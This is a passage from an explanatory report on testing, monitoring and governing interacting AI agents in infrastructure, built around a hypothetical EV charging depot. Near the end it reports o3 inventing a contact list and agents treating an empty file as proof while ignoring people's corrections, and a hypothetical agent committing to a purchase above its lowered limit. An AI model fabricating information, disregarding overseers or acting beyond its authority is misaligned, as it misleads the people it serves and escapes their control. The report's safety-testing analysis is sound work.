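|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Every 10 nights |
| 149 | 2% | Every 50 nights |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Every 2.7 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Every 27 years |

A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so 30,000 runs with one failure would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

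One failure in 27 years may be acceptable at one depot. But if a thousand depots use the same agents, one depot will fail every ten days on average, and a faulty update could make every depot fail on the same night.

No depot could collect 30,000 nights of live evidence, because that would take 82 years. Testing the agents and their safety gate separately requires far fewer runs. If the agents issue no dangerous commands in 300 nights without the gate, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that they issue them on fewer than 1 per cent of nights. If the gate then stops all 300 dangerous commands in a second test, it misses fewer than 1 per cent, with the same confidence. Multiplying the two limits implies that a dangerous command gets through on fewer than 1 night in 10,000, although the confidence falls to about 90 per cent because either estimate could be wrong.

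The multiplication is valid only if the gate's misses are independent of the agents' mistakes. A frozen meter can cause a dangerous command and also prevent the gate from detecting the danger. The 300 commands therefore need to include many that result from bad data.

### Runs that share a flaw

The depot's test has 500 runs in each condition, but they cover only 100 different nights, each run five times. Repeating an easy night adds little evidence. If outcomes on the same night have a correlation of ρ and each night is run m times, n runs give about as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ at 0.5, the 500 runs are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6 to 1.8 per cent.

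Every run also uses the same simulator. Perhaps there is a 5 per cent chance that it leaves out something, such as chargers that fail to respond to commands in hard frost, that would cause a failure one night in 50. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent, to the expected failure rate, ten times a target of 1 in 10,000. More runs in the same simulator would not reduce this added risk.

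A different kind of test might help. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend combining evidence from several methods with different weaknesses and checking that the results agree. They also want testers to check whether a test score predicts what happens in real use, which the depot can't do with the simulator alone.

### When the model changes

Test results apply to the version the engineers tested. As the simulated nuclear plant showed, a new model can undo a safeguard as well as change the agents' decisions. Strictly, the count of clean runs goes back to zero after a model change. Most of the old evidence probably still applies after a small update, but nobody can reliably calculate how much.

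Retesting in simulation is practical. If a simulated night takes ten minutes to run, 30,000 nights take 50 hours on 100 computers. The engineers can first replay the nights that caused trouble before on both the old and new versions, to catch any obvious deterioration. They then need to run fresh nights to calculate a new limit on the failure rate. The depot's contract should also let it delay an update and return to the previous version, because the test results go out of date if the supplier changes the model without notice.

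Other firms' agents can also make test results out of date. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same slots and have changed their strategies. Reid and colleagues advise operators to update their simulators regularly and to compare the agent's behaviour with its own earlier record. The depot could track its nightly peak load and the number of commands the gate rejects, and investigate if either starts to rise.

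### From the simulator to the chargers

Reid and colleagues describe four stages of testing: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot with extra safeguards, and full use with monitoring. The possible harm increases a little at each stage. If the results of one stage don't match those of the previous stage, the operator should find out why before continuing.

An operator of physical equipment can divide the middle stages further, by testing real equipment in a laboratory and by running the agents beside staff before they control anything. At the depot, the whole sequence might look like this:

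| Stage | What the agents control | What to measure | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing real | Overloads, undercharged lorries, rejected commands | The system misses a pass criterion |
| Laboratory | A few real chargers and meters | Response times, behaviour after a lost connection | The equipment behaves differently from the simulator |
| Beside staff | Nothing, as the planner runs the depot | Combined effect of all proposed commands | The commands together would exceed the limit |
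| Small, reversible actions | Four chargers | Near misses, corrections by staff | Near misses are more common than predicted |
| Wider authority | More chargers, a few at a time | Changes from earlier results, ability of staff to take over | The breaker trips, or someone adds or updates an agent |

Running beside staff exposes the agents to real data at almost no risk, but it can hide a joint failure. When the town's line carried 11 megawatts, each of the two agents would have proposed supplying 1.5 megawatts more, and each proposal would have looked right on its own. Adding up the proposals would show 3 megawatts where 1.5 were enough, but it wouldn't show the load swinging back and forth, because that happens only when the agents' actions change the next reading.

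A small pilot has a similar weakness. Four chargers can draw at most 600 kilowatts, so they can't overload a 1,000-kilowatt connection whatever the agents do. To make the pilot informative, the depot can give each firm two chargers and set a temporary limit of 200 kilowatts for all four. The agents then have to share power as tightly as they would with 20 lorries, but if they exceed the limit, the load will still be far below the connection's real rating.

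Sixty nights without an overload would only show that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. The pilot is more useful for checking the simulator. If the simulator predicts that the load will come within 5 per cent of the limit on one night in ten, the engineers should expect about six such near misses in 60 nights. If they see 15, they should go back to the simulator, because that many would occur in fewer than one in a thousand pilots if its prediction were right.

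Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear later under lighter supervision. If the planner fixes nine conflicts out of ten, the pilot will look ten times safer than normal operation. The depot should log every correction, use the simulator to estimate what would have happened without it, and reduce supervision to its normal level before the pilot ends. They also recommend that the people who try to break the system work independently of its developers, because the developers have deadlines to meet.

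Even good results may not persuade the person who has to approve the system. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues say that many agent systems never get past the experimental phase because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't list in advance. One solution is to approve a short list of actions instead of the agent as a whole. Another is to let the agent earn more authority over time, like an apprentice, though an employer can't hold software answerable for its mistakes. Staged release combines the two, but a named person still has to answer for each step.

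### Can people keep up?

Having a person approve every action may not make up for thin evidence. A planner who has to check 200 stock orders in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each. Reid and colleagues describe how people in that position come to trust the system and stop forming their own view, and approval becomes a habit. Over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a bad decision gets through.

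The suggested remedy is to limit how many decisions one person reviews. A manager can watch how long each approval takes, how often reviewers overrule the agents and how long requests wait. If there are too many requests, the operator has to slow the agents down, pause the least important ones or add reviewers. Automatic rules can handle actions that are easy to undo, which leaves people more time for unusual or irreversible ones.

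Planting known errors shows whether the reviews work. A hospital could mix 20 faulty rosters into those a reviewer checks in a month, and use software to block any that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves eight, they are catching about 60 per cent of such faults. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 could be missing up to 14 per cent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Reid and colleagues also suggest checking what reviewers catch when they have plenty of time. If reviewers do much better then, the problem is workload rather than lack of knowledge.

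The operator can preserve people's skills by reserving some decisions for them. For example, the depot's planner could schedule one night a week by hand. But practice doesn't guarantee that people can take over the whole job. When Britain's flight-planning program failed, staff entered about 60 plans an hour instead of the usual 800. An operator should measure how much work its staff can do without the agents and decide in advance which tasks they would drop.

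### Records that explain an action

After an incident, someone has to find out why the agents acted as they did, but an expert quoted by Wilden believes that most utilities could not work out which information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgement, but there are good technical reasons for the difficulty. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points out that an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on a model that may respond differently each time, so the same question may produce a different answer a week later.

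The operator has to save a record of each command at the depot when it happens. The record should contain the meter readings and their times, the messages the agent received, the versions of its model and instructions, the gate's prediction, the name of anyone who approved the command, and the next meter reading. The agent's own explanation is worth keeping but is weaker evidence, because, as Reid and colleagues note, a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

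Even with complete records, the cause of a failure can be unclear when several agents are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish failures where the decisive step is hard to find from those that have no decisive step. The town's swinging line is the second kind. Each agent's log would show sensible corrections, and an investigator would see the problem only by aligning both logs by time and noticing that the agents had used the same reading.

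Shared files also need a record of where they came from. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would have made the mistake much easier to spot.

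If the agents belong to different firms, each firm may hold only part of the record. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that under EU law, the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The two haulage firms could agree on common identifiers for their agents and give investigators access to both logs. Each firm could also sign its log cryptographically, which would show that it committed to that version of events, but not that the version is true.

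### New York asks for an inventory

Regulators are still collecting more basic information. The New York order of 17 September 2026 gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list their uses of AI and disclose their policies for it. The order only opens an inquiry, although Utility Dive's headline called it an audit. The commission will compare the policies with widely accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning.

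The order's definition of an AI system includes software that only makes predictions or recommendations, which is useful because forecasts can feed straight into dispatch. But an inventory that only lists separate uses won't show which systems affect one another. It would also need to include what data each system reads and what equipment it can change. If two systems rely on the same sensor or control the same part of the network, the utility should test them together.

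### Who can step in

The evidence that can be collected and the power to intervene both depend on who governs the agents. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments that nobody governs as a whole.

| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can stop them all | How to test the whole group |
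|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A hospital's scheduling, staffing and stock agents | The hospital | In its own simulator |
| Several, under shared rules | Two haulage firms' charging agents | The depot, if the firms have agreed to it | In a joint test |
| Nobody | Different makers' home batteries that follow a public price | Nobody | Only with stand-ins for the other agents |

A hospital that owns all its agents can pause them, withdraw their access or restore an earlier schedule. It still has to ensure that stopping a supervising agent also stops any agents that agent started, because they may otherwise keep running unnoticed. The hospital can also lose full control without changing anything itself. If a supplier starts using its own agent to answer the hospital's orders, the system then includes an agent the hospital doesn't control.

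Reid and colleagues use a hypothetical purchase to show the difficulty between firms. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. By then the agent has been negotiating for several days, and it checked its authority only at the start. It closes a deal above the new limit, and the company can't cancel it on its own. Checking the limit again just before committing would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to withdraw.

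At a shared depot, the agreement should state who may cut both firms' charging and under what conditions. For shared resources in general, Reid and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that slow or pause all the agents when their combined use passes a threshold. They want to keep the threshold secret so agents can't learn to exploit it. Secrecy makes sense in a market but less so at a depot, where the agents need to know the power limit to stay within it.

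In an open environment, no operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear whether the law would protect one that tried. The company that runs a street's wires could cut off the supply, but it can't reprogram the batteries connected to them. A firm can limit only its own agents, for example by capping how much they spend or how quickly they act. Tests are also weaker evidence here, because a stranger's agent may behave well in a test and differently afterwards. An agent here should have only as much authority as would be tolerable if the other agents behaved badly.

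### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal standard for such systems. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system must keep automatic logs, let people oversee and stop it, and be designed to help them stay aware that they may trust it too much. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into products, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was to let companies see the technical standards before they have to comply.

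The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Their documentation must also describe how they interact with other AI systems, where relevant. But these duties apply to each system separately, and the Act doesn't require two suppliers to test their products together, so two agents could each comply and still overload the line they share.

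American grid rules deal with interactions between agents indirectly. NERC's mandatory standards require certified people in real-time control positions and oblige operators to respond when the grid exceeds its limits. Operators violate the standards if they fail to act on an overload or stay too long beyond a limit that guards against cascading outages, but the overload itself is not a violation. This applies whether the overload came from two agents interacting or from a dispatcher's mistake. However, the standards don't set out how to test a group of agents, and they generally cover the high-voltage network, not a street transformer that fails because 50 cars charge at once.

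Official guidance is more specific about AI but has no legal force. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in industrial control, which include human oversight and a safe way to fail. A 2026 guide from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, deals with agents directly, but Reid and colleagues list it as guidance on single agents. Their own report, funded by the Australian government, covers interacting agents in much more detail but leaves the choice of safeguards to each organisation. For now, if the depot wants both firms to take part in a joint test before their agents control the chargers, it has to require that in their contracts.
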